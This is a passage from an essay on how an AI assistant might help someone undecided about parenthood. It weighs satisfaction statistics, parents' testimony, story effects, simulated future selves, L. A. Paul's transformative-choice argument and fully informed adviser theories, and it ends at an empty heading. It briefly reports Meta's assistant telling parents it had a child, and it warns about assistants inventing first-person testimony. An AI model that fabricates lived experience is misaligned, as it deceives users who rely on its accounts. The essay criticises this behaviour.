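Real surveys avoid the strict version of this problem by labelling points on the scale with words. In the German survey, 0 meant completely dissatisfied and 10 meant completely satisfied. But Villiger points out that the steps on such a scale may not be equal, so the change from "rather liked" to "liked" may be bigger than the change from "liked" to "extremely liked". People may also understand the words differently, and how much they like an outcome is only part of its value to them. Odermatt and Stutzer add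 that the same person may use the scale differently after a major event. After months of interrupted sleep, a parent might call a week "completely satisfying" when they would once have called it tolerable.

Villiger's argument is convincing against an assistant that tries to calculate what parenthood would be worth to the user. It is weaker against reporting how many people were glad they made a choice, because that does not require converting a score. The share of parents who would choose the same again is therefore often a better figure to give than an average rating, although Paul and Healy's objection still applies.

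The assistant also has to be clear about which question people answered. Levitt asked his participants how happy they were, whether they had made the correct decision and whether they would make the same one again. After two months, happiness had a correlation of only 0.18 with believing the decision was correct and 0.10 with being willing to make it again, where 1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none. These figures include minor decisions, and the correlations were somewhat stronger for the most important ones. Still, many people can be unhappy and stand by their choice, so "parents are less happy" and "parents regret having children" are very different claims.

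Paul's charge of inauthenticity applies to all these figures, since they reflect the values of a group's average member.

### Two replies to the 34-year-old

Here is a bad reply to "Should I have a child?", which borrows the invented 80% from the example above:

> Yes. About 80% of parents are satisfied with their decision, and research shows that people who can't make up their minds end up happier if they choose change.

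The reply's main fault is false confidence. The first figure comes mostly from people who were already eager, and the second claim applies Levitt's average to a question on which he found no clear effect. The reply could also sway the user, because it mentions the satisfied 80% but omits the other 20% and everyone who stayed childless, and the user would have trouble noticing these omissions.

It is hard to know how strong that influence would be. Levitt showed each participant a randomly chosen fact about their decision, and the choice of fact made no significant difference to what they did. But in his example, about quitting a job, one fact was that job openings were rising and the other was that unemployed people are happier than people who dislike their jobs. Both favour quitting, so the result is not good evidence that one-sided facts are harmless.

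The assistant would also be paternalistic if it left out the discouraging figures because it thought the person needed a push, or if it refused to give any figures because averages can mislead. The 34-year-old asked for facts and can understand a caveat.

A better reply would be:

> I can show you how parents have fared as a group, but much of that research compares people who wanted children with people who didn't or couldn't have them, so it may not apply to you if you're torn. The one experiment I know of with undecided people was too small to answer this question, and it ended before babies conceived during it would have been born. Figures on sleep, income and relationships are easier to interpret. Would you like those for parents and non-parents in your country? It would also help to know whether you're leaning one way.

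This reply creates much less false confidence because it explains why the evidence does not settle the matter and whom it describes. It can still influence the decision. A hesitant person may take so many warnings as a reason not to have a child, so the reply offers figures for both groups and does not hint that the uncertainty favours either. Letting the person choose what to see also keeps paternalism low. If they still want the overall satisfaction rate, the assistant should give it along with the share of parents who were dissatisfied, the age of their children and whatever is known about how eager those parents were beforehand.

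## Relaying the testimony of people who have lived it

A figure such as "80% satisfied" does not show the 34-year-old what satisfied parents are satisfied with. Parents can fill in some of that by describing an ordinary day, which of their fears came true, and what they stopped caring about and whether they mind. Some of these accounts come from people who were torn beforehand, whom published averages rarely separate from the eager ones. If Paul is right, no account can convey what parenthood is like, just as no description could have taught Mary what seeing red is like, but the 34-year-old may still learn things that bear on the decision.

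The drawback of relaying testimony is that a handful of accounts covers very few people, and someone has to choose which. People also tend to give too little weight to how others say they felt, and they can give too much to a good story.

### What a stranger's report is worth

The best-known evidence for asking other people comes from *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert, 2009), which reports two experiments that the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues ran with students. In the first, 25 women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a particular man. Some had his profile and photograph, while others knew only how much another woman, a stranger to them, had enjoyed her date with him. Each woman then received the missing information before her date. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*,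 relying on the stranger's report halved the gap between predicted and actual enjoyment.

In the second experiment, 88 students wrote a story that someone would supposedly use to assign them one of three personality types. Before getting their result, half read descriptions of the types and predicted how they would feel about each. The others made their prediction knowing only how one earlier student had felt on getting the unflattering type. All the students then received that type, and the second group's errors in predicting their feelings were 63% smaller.

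Contrary to these results, three quarters of the women thought the profile would have given them the better prediction. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) reports that both groups still preferred to have the profile and photograph for their next date. Gilbert's explanation is that people who imagine an event focus on the wrong features and expect their feelings to last too long, while someone who has just been through it doesn't have to imagine it.

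A five-minute date has little in common with raising a child. The women were predicting a familiar kind of experience, and the stranger had met the same man, whereas no other parent has had the child that the 34-year-old would have. The date was short and presumably didn't change the women's values, so they rated it by the same values they had when they made their predictions. Gilbert's method also works poorly when people's emotional responses vary widely, according to Harvard Magazine, which treats such cases as rare. Parenthood may well be one of them, because parents disagree so much about it.

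Gilbert also says that the other person's experience must be recent, because people are bad at remembering how happy they were. A mother with a two-year-old can therefore describe life with a two-year-old more reliably than her own father, who is thinking back several decades. So an assistant can look for accounts from parents at several stages, each describing the stage they are in.

The 34-year-old will also already know a good deal about babies when hearing how parents feel. *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings* (Walsh and Ayton, 2009) tested how people predict their own happiness when they have both a description of an experience and a rating from people who have lived it. The study asked 591 people, nearly all of them students, to predict how happy they would be after a year with a chronic illness. One group read a description of kidney disease and dialysis. Another learned only that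 ten people with the unnamed condition rated their happiness at 6.5 on average, on a scale from 1 to 9, which was close to the students' own average of 6.8. A third group received both.

People who saw only the patients' happiness rating made the forecasts closest to it. Forecasts by those who also read a description of dialysis were further from the rating, and those who read only the description were the most pessimistic. Even the first group expected to be less happy than the patients said they were. In later studies with an invented illness, people discounted the ratings of 1,000 patients as much as those of 10. None of the participants developed an illness, so a forecast counts as accurate here only if it was close to the patients' average. Still, an assistant that tells the 34-year-old how parents rate their lives should expect the 34-year-old to think, perhaps wrongly, that their own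 experience would be different.

All these studies tested less than what most people mean by testimony. The strangers and patients reported how they had felt, in effect as a score, without telling the story behind it.

### How stories move people

Most of the evidence on stories comes from patient decision aids, which are leaflets, videos and websites that help people choose between treatments. *Can narrative help people engage with and understand information without being persuasive?* (Freeman, Tanase and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which people chose a treatment for angina, a heart condition that causes chest pain. Everyone read that bypass surgery helps 75% of patients and that angioplasty, a less invasive procedure, helps 50%. They then read accounts by invented patients. When surgery succeeded in one account and failed in another, 30% of readers chose surgery.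 When it succeeded in three accounts and failed in one, matching the 75% success rate, 44% chose it.

That seems to favour a mix of stories in proportion to the statistics. But in a second study, which used more accounts of angioplasty, the mix made little difference. Among people who read the even split, 34% chose surgery, compared with 37% of those who read the proportionate mix and 58% of those who read no accounts. Even the proportionate mix led many readers away from surgery, the treatment with the better success rate.

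One remedy is to make the numbers as easy to take in as the stories. *Reducing the influence of anecdotal reasoning on people's health care decisions* (Fagerlin, Wang and Ubel, 2005) tested this with a similar angina scenario. When the cure rates appeared in ordinary prose, 41% of people chose surgery after representative accounts and 20% after unrepresentative ones. When the researchers added a quiz and a pictograph, which shows a percentage as a picture, the figures were 38% and 44%, no longer a statistically significant difference. In their second study, a quiz alone had no effect, while a pictograph raised the share choosing surgery from 27% to 40%.

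Pictures may not be enough to offset a discouraging story, though. In *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information*, Line, Jaramillo and colleagues (2024) told people about a fictional trial in which vitamin B-12 injections worked for 87.3% of 1,000 patients with chronic headaches. Some then read about Jamie, a patient in that trial whose headaches had persisted. Jamie was already counted in the 12.7% the injections hadn't helped, so her story added nothing to the statistics. Across four experiments, including one that tested visual aids, negative stories like hers still affected whether people thought a treatment worked, whether they would try it and whether they would support giving it to a child.

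These results apply only partly to parenthood. People choosing a headache treatment all want the headaches to stop, and a success rate measures that. Prospective parents differ in what they want, and a parent's account can include something that no survey covered, such as how it feels to be unable to leave the house on a whim. Someone who changes their mind after reading it may have learned something. But an account that adds no information could sway them just as much, and they would have trouble telling whether they had learned anything.

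People may not notice when a story sways them. Freeman and colleagues tried to write a story that would inform without persuading. They gave 1,309 people the same facts about a fictional drug, either as bullet points or as a journalist's investigation on behalf of a friend with the disease, and kept emotional language out of both. Readers of the story were slightly more opposed to licensing the drug, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but did not rate the text as more persuasive. The researchers suspect that small differences in wording drew attention to the drug's risks. An assistant makes many such wording choices when it paraphrases a parent's account.

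Reviews of the field reach similar conclusions. In all 13 studies covered by *Do personal stories make patient decision aids more effective?* (2013), people's judgements or decisions differed when the aid included a patient's story. *Features of Computer-Based Decision Aids* (2016) concluded that patient narratives lowered the quality of decision-making. In *Do Personal Stories Make Patient Decision Aids More Effective?* (2021), Shaffer, Brodney and colleagues reviewed 170 newer articles and decided against making stories a required part of decision aids. They did not reject stories outright, because stories can also help people understand information and forecast their own feelings. In one experiment they describe, one-sided comments on social media swayed people's attitudes to home birth, especially when the comments included personal stories, but comments from several points of view did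 not.

Shaffer and colleagues also separate stories by content. An outcome story tells how things turned out, a process story tells how someone reached their decision, and an experience story describes daily life with a condition or treatment. They cite work in which process stories led people to spend longer looking for information, and experience stories made them feel better informed. Outcome stories written to persuade may be unsuitable when there is no clear best option. For the 34-year-old, "we spent a weekend writing down what we'd each be sorry to lose" is probably more useful and easier to weigh than "best thing I ever did". Process stories can still sway people's opinions, as one did in Freeman and colleagues' experiment.

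Dougherty and colleagues and Sharadin would want the 34-year-old to hear from similar people, whose reactions are better evidence. However, *Person-based co-design of a decision aid template* warns that readers may be led by whichever narrator they feel closest to, and that pictures could strengthen the effect. An assistant that knows the user's age, job and taste in films could find a parent who matches on all three. Shared taste in films would make the parent's account more appealing without making it much more informative. An assistant should therefore match people on things that plausibly affect how parenthood goes, such as money, health, family support and how sure they were beforehand.

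### Accounts from an assistant that has lived none of it

Unlike a friend with children, an AI assistant can't speak from experience about being a parent, but it can easily produce text that sounds as if it did. In 2024 Meta's assistant told a parents' group on Facebook that it had a child. Readers could dismiss that claim as absurd, but they are less likely to notice the problem with a sentence such as "as any parent will tell you, the first year is brutal and you wouldn't change a thing", which sounds like testimony but doesn't come from any particular person.

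When asked for a parent's story, a language model writes a plausible one based on patterns in the many accounts it learned from. The story may resemble what parents often write, but readers can't ask the narrator a follow-up question, find out what happened a year later or check whether any of it is true. It also tends to leave out the unusual details that make a real account worth reading.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) found a related fault when they compared people's own answers with those of language models told to answer as members of various social groups. The models made members of each group sound more alike than they are, and their answers tended to resemble what outsiders imagine those members would say. Someone thinking of emigrating who asks for "a typical Nigerian nurse's experience of moving to Britain" could get a stereotype written in the first person. The models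 in that study are now old, and newer ones may write more varied characters. The main problem would remain, because those characters would still be invented, and readers would find them easier to believe.

An assistant needs to distinguish clearly between finding people's accounts and writing them itself. If it can search, it can point to a named or at least traceable source. If it can't, it can describe in general terms what parents often report, say that this is a summary from its training, and avoid attributing it to any particular person.

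### Talking to a simulated future self

Some researchers deliberately cross that line by building a simulated future self, an AI character that speaks as the user would after choosing one of the options. Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, tested this in a randomised trial with 192 Americans aged 18 to 28. Each participant named a decision they were unsure about and two options. The system then aged a photograph of them by 30 years, cloned their voice and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write memories of the life that followed each choice. Participants talked to one, two or three of these avatars for about 7 to 10 minutes in total, while a control group thought about their decision alone.

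| Whom participants talked to | People | What happened | Control group (37 people) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future self who took option A | 38 | 18.4% moved to A | 8.1% | 0.068 |
| Future self who took option B | 39 | 15.4% moved to B | 5.3% | 0.054 |
| Both of these future selves | 38 | 34.2% switched | 10.8% | 0.015 |
| Both, plus one who took an option the AI suggested | 40 | 20.0% chose the new option | 2.7% | 0.019 |

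A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the avatars made no difference. The abstract describes the effect of a single avatar as significant, but neither result reaches the usual threshold of 0.05. Elsewhere, the paper gives the control figure for option B as 2.7%. The counts are also small, with seven people against three for option A.

Meeting both future selves had the clearest effect, and about a third of people changed their minds afterwards. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend this balanced format as the default. It avoids favouring one side, but the trial gives no reason to think that the people who switched chose better. Their decisional conflict, a measure of how uncertain and torn someone feels, fell no more than it did among people who had just sat and thought. People who switched also had weaker intentions to act on their new choice. Nobody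 followed the participants afterwards, so what they went on to do is unknown.

The result for the third option is harder to interpret. Someone torn between medicine and engineering might meet a future self who had become a professor of bioengineering. Science News' *Struggling with a hard life choice?* reports that the researchers gave the control group no such suggestion and only asked whether they would choose a path they had not considered before. The 20.0% therefore reflects both a new idea and an avatar promoting it, and a one-line suggestion in plain text might have worked just as well. The decision scientist Simon van Baal told Science News that people may also be drawn to an option because it is new, as shoppers are. He would have liked a control group that talked to a living person.

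Every avatar described a good outcome, because imagining bad futures can cause distress. That is a fair concern in an experiment on people with real decisions to make, but showing only good outcomes is a serious flaw in an adviser. A 34-year-old who met two avatars with their own face, one a contented parent and the other contented and childless, would learn that each life can go well, which they presumably knew, but not how often either goes badly or what that is like. Only six of the 192 decisions concerned relationships or family, and most were about education, careers and moving.

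Villiger's objection would apply even to a simulation that included bad outcomes. He argues that a simulated self is no better a guide than a real person who resembles the user. The user's answers to a questionnaire, like a diary or a viewing history, only narrow the reference class, so what the avatar says about parenthood still comes from other people. The user can draw the same inference from a real parent who resembles them, and that parent has experienced parenthood.

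A simulation can draw on thousands of similar people, which no single friend can match. But what the avatar says is then an estimate from a reference class, which a chart could show along with its margin of error. The ageing face and cloned voice make the estimate more gripping without making it more accurate. Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge that persuasion through a person's own face, voice and values is particularly hard to detect or resist.

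The name "digital twin" adds to the problem. *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani, 2026) points out that an engineer's digital twin models a physical object, such as a turbine. Sensors keep the model up to date, and engineers can test its predictions. A 64-year-old version of our user does not exist, so there is nothing to measure. The paper also considers a looser standard, which counts a model as a twin if the person recognises its words as something they might have said. That test could mislead someone facing a transformative choice. If parenthood changes what people care about, they might not recognise themselves in an accurate future self, and may be reassured by a familiar-sounding avatar that leaves the change out.

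Simulated selves are still useful as an exercise in imagination, which is how their designers describe them, but people can do much of this without an avatar. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Letters from Future Self*, asked 36 young South Koreans to write to themselves a few years ahead. Some then wrote the reply themselves, some received one from an AI, and some chatted with an AI playing their future self. The AI letters made the exercise more engaging, but benefits such as clearer career goals were similar in all three groups. With only 12 people in each group, the study could have been too small to detect a moderate difference. Even so, an assistant can reasonably suggest that the 34-year-old write two letters, one from a future with children and one from a future without, since the guesses in them will at least be their own.

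If a user would rather have the assistant play their future self, it should agree, since it would be paternalistic to refuse an adult a story about their own life. The assistant should clearly label the story as fiction, offer a future for each choice, and include some bad days in both.

### Choosing and presenting accounts

An assistant with access to real accounts has to decide which ones to show. Freeman and colleagues cite a review of published decision aids which found that, of 30 examples, 70% contained only stories of satisfaction. The designers may not have meant to mislead anyone. Satisfied people are pleasant to quote, and an assistant that picks whatever reads best will probably make the same mistake. Some working rules follow from the evidence so far:

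- Select people by their situation before the choice, never by how it turned out. "Unsure at about your age" is a fair criterion, while "glad they did it" decides the answer in advance.
- Include people who took the other option. For the 34-year-old this means people who chose to stay childless, and preferably some who drifted into it.
- Put any available figures next to the stories, as a picture if possible. Two happy accounts and two unhappy ones otherwise suggest that half of all parents are unhappy.
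- Prefer accounts of how people decided and what their days are like to bare verdicts.
- Say who wrote each account, when, how old their child was and where the user can read the whole of it. Mark an anonymous post as anonymous, since nobody can confirm that its author has children or even exists.
- Quote where possible, and keep summaries as flat as the original allows.
- Never write a composite parent, and never say "we" or "in my experience".

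These rules sometimes conflict. For example, the assistant may find almost no recent, named accounts by people who were undecided about having a child, had one and now regret it, because few people would publish that where their child could read it. The assistant may then have to choose between a traceable account and a frank one. It can use an anonymous account if it explains why.

Suppose the 34-year-old has said that they would like to hear from other people. A good reply might be:

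> I've never had a child or decided against one, so I can't tell you what either is like. I can look for accounts by four people who were about as unsure as you are, two who had a child and two who didn't, and link to each one. I won't choose them by how happy they sound. Four people can't show you how common any outcome is, so I'll add survey figures where I can find good ones. If you know someone with a small child, you could also ask them what last Tuesday was like, since they can answer your follow-up questions. Should I try to match anything about your situation, such as money, health or having family nearby?

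The second paragraph may be the most valuable part. Friends are biased too, and some will want others to make the same choice they did, but the 34-year-old knows these friends and can take their biases into account.

The main risk of this reply is still its influence on the user. One of the four accounts will probably be the most vivid, and the user may remember it long after forgetting the survey figures. The assistant can reduce this effect by asking which account stayed with them and whether they learned something new from it or it was just well written. If the user then asks for only happy stories, the assistant should provide them and mention once that they are all happy.

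## Presenting the choice as a question of whether to find out

Even with the figures and several parents' accounts, the 34-year-old may be unable to tell which life they would enjoy more. Paul thinks nobody can answer that question beforehand, so people should stop relying on it. In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) recommends that they instead ask whether they want to discover what this life is like and who they would become by living it.

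### Changing the question

The expected value calculation lacked a value for living as a parent. Instead of supplying one, Paul has the person value discovering what parenthood is like, whether it turns out well or badly.

Asking whether to find out makes the calculation possible again. The probability of the discovery is close to 1, because anyone who raises a child finds out what raising that child is like. Its value depends on how much the 34-year-old wants to find out and how willing they are to let their preferences change, both of which they can know today. They also no longer need to decide how much weight to give the values they would have as a parent, because they choose by their present preferences, including any preference about whether to keep the ones they have.

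*Choosing to be changed* (McQueen, 2017) describes a case that suits this approach. A woman is considering becoming a soldier purely because she wants to know what battle is like. She is not strongly patriotic and has no family tradition of service. She cannot know how she would experience combat or what it would do to her, but she knows she wants to find out.

People who choose for the sake of discovery give up the hope of picking the life that will turn out better for them. Someone who has a child for this reason accepts whatever they discover, and being unhappy afterwards would not show that they chose irrationally. They also give up the person they would otherwise have been. Paul's example is a man blind from birth who is considering an operation that would let him see. He would probably lose some of his skill at getting around without sight, and his relationships would change. Paul also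 takes up John McCoy and Tomer Ullman's suggestion that people enjoy imagining such choices but agonise over real ones because a real choice closes off the other possible lives.

Refusing to find out can be just as rational. Someone who stays childless for this kind of reason chooses to keep their current life and self. Paul rejects the paternalistic idea that they have failed to see what is best for them, even if they would have been happier as a parent. She points out that people seem content after a frontal lobotomy, but that this is not a reason to have one. Encouraging figures about parents therefore give an assistant no grounds for treating a refusal as a mistake.

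### How much finding out is worth

Villiger's 2024 survey of the debate reports that few philosophers accepted Paul's proposal. Their most obvious complaint is that satisfying one's curiosity seems a small benefit compared with decades of happiness or misery. Kauppinen, in *What's So Great About Experience?*, illustrates this with invented scores:

| | Having a child | Not having a child |
|---|---|---|
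| Finding out, or never finding out, what being this child's parent is like | +10 | −10 |
| Finding out, or never finding out, what staying childless is like | −5 | +5 |
| How the life itself goes | −100 to 100 | 20 to 60 |

The first two rows favour having a child by 10 points, but the last row could favour either option by far more. The 10 points would change the answer only if parenthood scored less than 10 points below the childless life in the last row. If every score for parenthood between −100 and 100 were equally likely, that would happen one time in 20.

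Paul leaves the last row out because nobody has evidence about where in that range they would fall. Kauppinen replies that ignoring something important does not make a choice rational, and compares it to choosing a restaurant by its food without considering the price. The comparison is a little unfair because a diner can look up the price, but a diner who couldn't would still have good reason to worry about it.

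Paul's argument makes this objection harder to answer. Villiger's survey points out that Paul has not explained why the unknown part of parenthood could outweigh every other consideration but could not outweigh the value of discovery.

A more modest version of the proposal is still defensible. McQueen distinguishes the strong claim that discovery is the only rational basis for a transformative choice from the weaker claim that it is one reason among several, and thinks Paul holds the weaker one. Kauppinen also notes that Paul, in correspondence, did not fully endorse the idea that discovery is enough. As one reason among several, discovery can break a tie. McQueen gives the example of someone who has good reasons on both sides because they value family life and caring for others but also travel and time alone. If they like new experiences, that could reasonably decide the matter. One life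 might still turn out much better than the other, since only their current reasons are tied, but they have already used the evidence they could get.

In *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, Bykvist (2019) doubts that people can know the value of the discovery in advance. If that value lies in how making the discovery feels, they face the original problem again, because they cannot know the feeling before they have it. Bykvist says from experience that learning how Vegemite tastes felt quite different from learning what being a parent is like, so one discovery is a poor guide to another. Bykvist's 2015 review of Paul's book adds that many people do not care how a discovery feels. If the value instead depends on how much the person wants to know, they can judge it in advance. But curiosity is then an ordinary consideration to weigh against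 happiness and duty, and nobody needs to reframe the choice around it.

An assistant can use this second reading, which only requires it to ask whether curiosity is one of the person's reasons. It should also ask why the person is curious. Bykvist observes that people may want to know how durian, a pungent fruit, tastes because they expect to like it, or because they want others to think them daring. Similarly, a person who wants to find out what parenthood is like only because they expect to love it is still relying on a forecast. The assistant can test for this by asking, "Would you still want to find out if it turned out to be hard?"

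### Both lives are unknown

Paul tends to write as if a person who refuses a new experience carries on as before. Kauppinen, crediting a referee, objects that people who never marry find out what it is like to remain unmarried, which is not the same as having been unmarried so far. The 34-year-old knows what it is like to be childless at 34 but not at 60. They will discover something either way, so a question that mentions discovery only for having a child makes parenthood sound like the adventurous option.

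Paul comes closer to accepting this in her later wording, where she describes people who refuse as keeping their current selves "at least for the time being". She could add that the childless life is more familiar, especially over the next few years, but that is a difference of degree. Kauppinen's scores reflect it, with a range of 40 points for the childless life and 200 for parenthood.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Paul's proposal does not help someone choose between two transformative options. A person might want to discover both parenthood and life in a religious order, but be able to have only one. Paul replies that they must then choose which kind of life to discover, which describes their problem accurately but gives them no way to solve it. If refusing also brings discoveries, this objection applies more widely, and the 34-year-old has much the same problem.

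According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Agnes Callard thinks the difficulty comes from valuing discovery for its own sake, which gives people no way to value one discovery more than another. She appeals instead to proleptic reasons, which people act on before they fully grasp them. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) gives the example of someone who signs up for a music appreciation class. They must already care a little about classical music, but they take the class to learn what is valuable about it.

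A person can use reasons like this to rank two unknown lives because they may already care more about one of them. An assistant could ask the 34-year-old what attracts them to each life, and accept an answer they can't fully explain, such as liking the noise at a friend's dinner table. The choice would then rest partly on a guess about what is good in each life, which is less tidy than Paul's question but probably closer to how people decide.

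### The child and the partner

Wanting to find out what something is like can sound like a poor reason when someone gives it to another person who has to live with the result. McQueen imagines a person asking their partner, "Why did you marry me?", and hearing that it was to find out what it would be like. A child who asked why their parents had them would be no happier with that answer. Bykvist considers wanting to find out a perfectly good reason to try durian but says it would usually sound "frivolous and self-absorbed" as a reason to become a parent.

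McQueen also discusses an objection from the philosopher Shupe about parents deciding whether their deaf child should have a cochlear implant, a device that gives some access to sound. Shupe argues that the parents should not base the decision on what they themselves want to discover, because what matters most is what the implant will be like for the child. Shupe is more willing to accept Paul's approach for having a child or changing career because, in Shupe's view, these choices mainly affect the person making them. McQueen disagrees, and seems right at least about having a child, since it is hard to think of anyone that decision affects more than the child.

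The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Paul could call this a moral objection, which would apply equally to someone who had a child out of ordinary self-interest. Paul agrees that moral values should influence who people choose to become, but thinks they often fail to settle these choices. This is a fair defence of her theory, but it does not help an assistant that asks only whether the user wants to find out what the experience is like, because the user can answer without mentioning the child or the partner. McQueen and Kauppinen think people should decide mainly by their commitments, relationships and projects, whatever the experience turns out to be like.

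### When an assistant asks the question

People who read Paul's book have chosen to read philosophy, but the 34-year-old typed five words, perhaps hoping for some facts. An assistant that replies with the discovery question is offering them a philosophy of life. The question suggests that forecasts of happiness are of little use, that what a life is like from the inside matters most, and that a big decision is a way of making oneself. Philosophers dispute all three claims, but a user who has never heard of the debate will not realise that the assistant has taken a side.

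Villiger, writing about hard choices, argues that text from an AI becomes a person's reason only if they recognise it as a reason and adopt it. By that standard, an assistant may offer the discovery question if the user is free to reject it. The question avoids false confidence about how parenthood will go, but someone worn out by months of indecision may seize on any question they can finally answer. Saying "Yes, I want to find out" can make them feel the matter is settled, even though it doesn't resolve concerns about money, the partner's wishes or the chance of being unhappy.

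An assistant also cannot justify pushing a user towards parenthood by predicting that the user will be grateful, since parenthood might itself produce the gratitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same problem for nudges, which steer people towards an option without removing the others. Defenders of nudges justify them by what people's future selves will judge best.

Akhlaghi argues for a moral duty not to interfere when people shape themselves through transformative choices. *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?* objects that Akhlaghi asserts the right behind this duty without really arguing for it. A simpler reason for an assistant to avoid loaded wording is that such wording can influence people without their noticing.

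Here is a loaded version for the 34-year-old:

> You can't learn what being a parent is like from statistics. The real question is whether you're ready to find out who you could become, or would rather stay as you are.

The first sentence is defensible, but it dismisses figures that may still be useful. "The real question" makes every other consideration seem irrelevant. "Ready" implies that having a child is the next step and that anyone who declines hasn't reached it yet. "Who you could become" suggests improvement, while "stay as you are" makes the childless life sound timid and leaves out everything the person would discover by living it. A question could be just as loaded in the other direction, such as whether they would gamble a life they love on becoming a stranger.

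A more even-handed version would be:

> You've looked at the figures and the accounts, and you still sound torn. The philosopher L. A. Paul suggests a different question that some people find helpful. You can't fully know what it would be like for you to be a parent, or to spend the next thirty years without children. Would you want to find out what either life is like, even if it turned out to be hard? Wanting to keep the life you have is just as good a reason, and it's fine if finding out doesn't matter much to you. The question also leaves out your partner and the child, so it can't settle this by itself. If it doesn't help, we can drop it.

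This version includes the source of the idea, so the user can look it up and see that other people reject it. It presents both lives as partly unknown and gives the user a respectable way to choose either one, or to refuse the question. It is also longer and duller, and an assistant trained to write engaging replies might well produce something closer to the first version. It still isn't neutral, because it draws attention to what each life would be like for the user, and "find out" sounds pleasant.

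### When to offer it

The discovery question is most useful late in the conversation, once the person has the facts they wanted and is still stuck. By then they may be going back over the same figures, hoping to learn how they would feel. Explaining that they can't learn this from any figure may come as a relief. The question can also help someone whose difficulty is mainly about loss. Paul asks which possible selves a person could bear to give up, and the 34-year-old may find that easier to answer than which life would make them happier.

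Whether to find out what an experience is like is a bad question when one option threatens serious and irreversible harm. Under Paul's proposal, this discovery is valuable whether the experience is good or bad, so the proposal by itself supports trying heroin as much as trying durian. People already know enough to tell that an option like heroin would be bad for them, as Kauppinen notes about living with an abusive spouse.

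Staying put can sometimes be harmful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher McKinnon's argument that choosing to transition can be rational for trans people who are severely depressed and at risk of suicide before transitioning. Even if they do not know exactly what transitioning will be like, the alternative is so bad that the choice can make sense. Asking someone in that position whether they are curious about a new life would trivialise their reasons.

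Pressure from other people is another reason to hold the question back. Paul excludes anyone who becomes a parent because of social pressure, but a person under pressure may not describe their situation that way. If a reluctant user's parents keep asking about grandchildren, talk of discovery could give the user an attractive reason to do what their parents want. The 34-year-old's partner would be content either way, but the assistant knows nothing about the rest of the family. Before bringing up discovery, it can ask the 34-year-old whether they would still be considering a child if nobody else minded what they chose.

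## Declining to estimate what the person would choose if informed

If the 34-year-old is still undecided after that, they may ask the assistant to estimate their informed choice: "You've read everything I've told you. If I knew what both lives were really like, which would I pick?" The case for declining is that nobody has a way to work out the answer, however much they know about the user. The request still seems fair, because the answer would rest on the user's values and not on the assistant's opinion.

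### The fully informed adviser

What a person would choose if informed is a good guide when they have made a factual mistake. In a LessWrong post about ideal advisers, crazy88 and a co-author describe a person who wants to drink a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. An adviser should go by what that person would want if they knew. *On the limits of idealized values* has a stranger case, in which Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, unaware that it is an unconscious robot built by aliens. If he knew, he would stop caring about it in that way.

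In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton turned this idea into a general account of what is good for a person. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes his definition, in which A is an actual person and A+ is the same person with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of their own psychology, history and circumstances. What is good for A is whatever A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's position.

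The test is what A+ would want A to do, because what A+ would want to do itself can depend on knowledge that A lacks. For example, someone who is going to the cinema should look up when the film starts. A+ already knows, so A+ would not want to look it up but would still want A to do so.

On this account, an adviser should work out what A+ would say and pass it on. A comment under the LessWrong post describes how an AI could do this in the bleach case. It would build a model of how the person makes decisions, replace their beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and run the model again. This works because learning what is in the glass does not change how much the person likes water. But learning what it is like to be a parent may change what the 34-year-old likes, and then there is no fixed set of values to run the model on.

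### Why one adviser cannot know both lives

The philosopher David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), raised several objections to accounts like Railton's. According to crazy88 and the co-author, two of these objections build on the claims that people can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. To be fully informed, A+ would therefore have to live one life, forget it completely, live the other, and then regain all the memories.

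For the 34-year-old, that would mean raising a child for thirty years, going back to 34 with no memory of it, and spending the same thirty years childless. At the end they would remember both. A contented childless 64-year-old might remember a daughter who does not exist, and be heartbroken. We could learn very little from their grief about how good the childless life was while they were living it. Sobel also thinks the process might drive A+ mad. Another of his objections is that A+, used to a much richer existence, might decide that someone as limited as A would be better off dead. His last is that A+ at 40 may disagree with A+ at 70, and we would have no way to tell which of them to believe.

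Connie Rosati added two objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review. A person can compare liquorice and peach ice cream by trying both, because eating one does not change the tastes they bring to the other. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity is different, because each life develops some sensibilities and stifles others, and fully appreciating each one takes a certain sort of person. Rosati argues that an adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they had no personality left with which to prefer one.

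Her other objection is that a person may have no reason to care what A+ wants. Someone who hates chocolate does not have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of them would. A 34-year-old who dreads being absorbed by family life could say the same about an A+ who has spent thirty years loving a child.

Norlin replies that Rosati never proves that such an adviser is impossible, only that trying to imagine one leads to difficulties. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't help an assistant, which would need to know what A+ would say. Norlin more usefully suggests that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories that require a person to know everything about their options. She might accept a theory that asks what a person would want if they knew everything they are *capable* of knowing. An assistant can help someone get closer to that knowledge by finding facts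 and people's accounts for them, which doesn't require anyone to have lived both lives.

The LessWrong post describes a possible way to keep the full ideal. An AI would simulate many versions of the person, developed from different ages and along different paths, and let them vote and trade with one another like members of a parliament. No member would need to have lived every life or to undergo amnesia. According to the post, however, each member would still lack the experience to compare their life with all the others. The programmer could also decide the result by choosing how many versions of each kind to simulate. If every simulated parent votes for having a child and every childless version votes against, the side with more members wins.

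### Approval that comes after the choice

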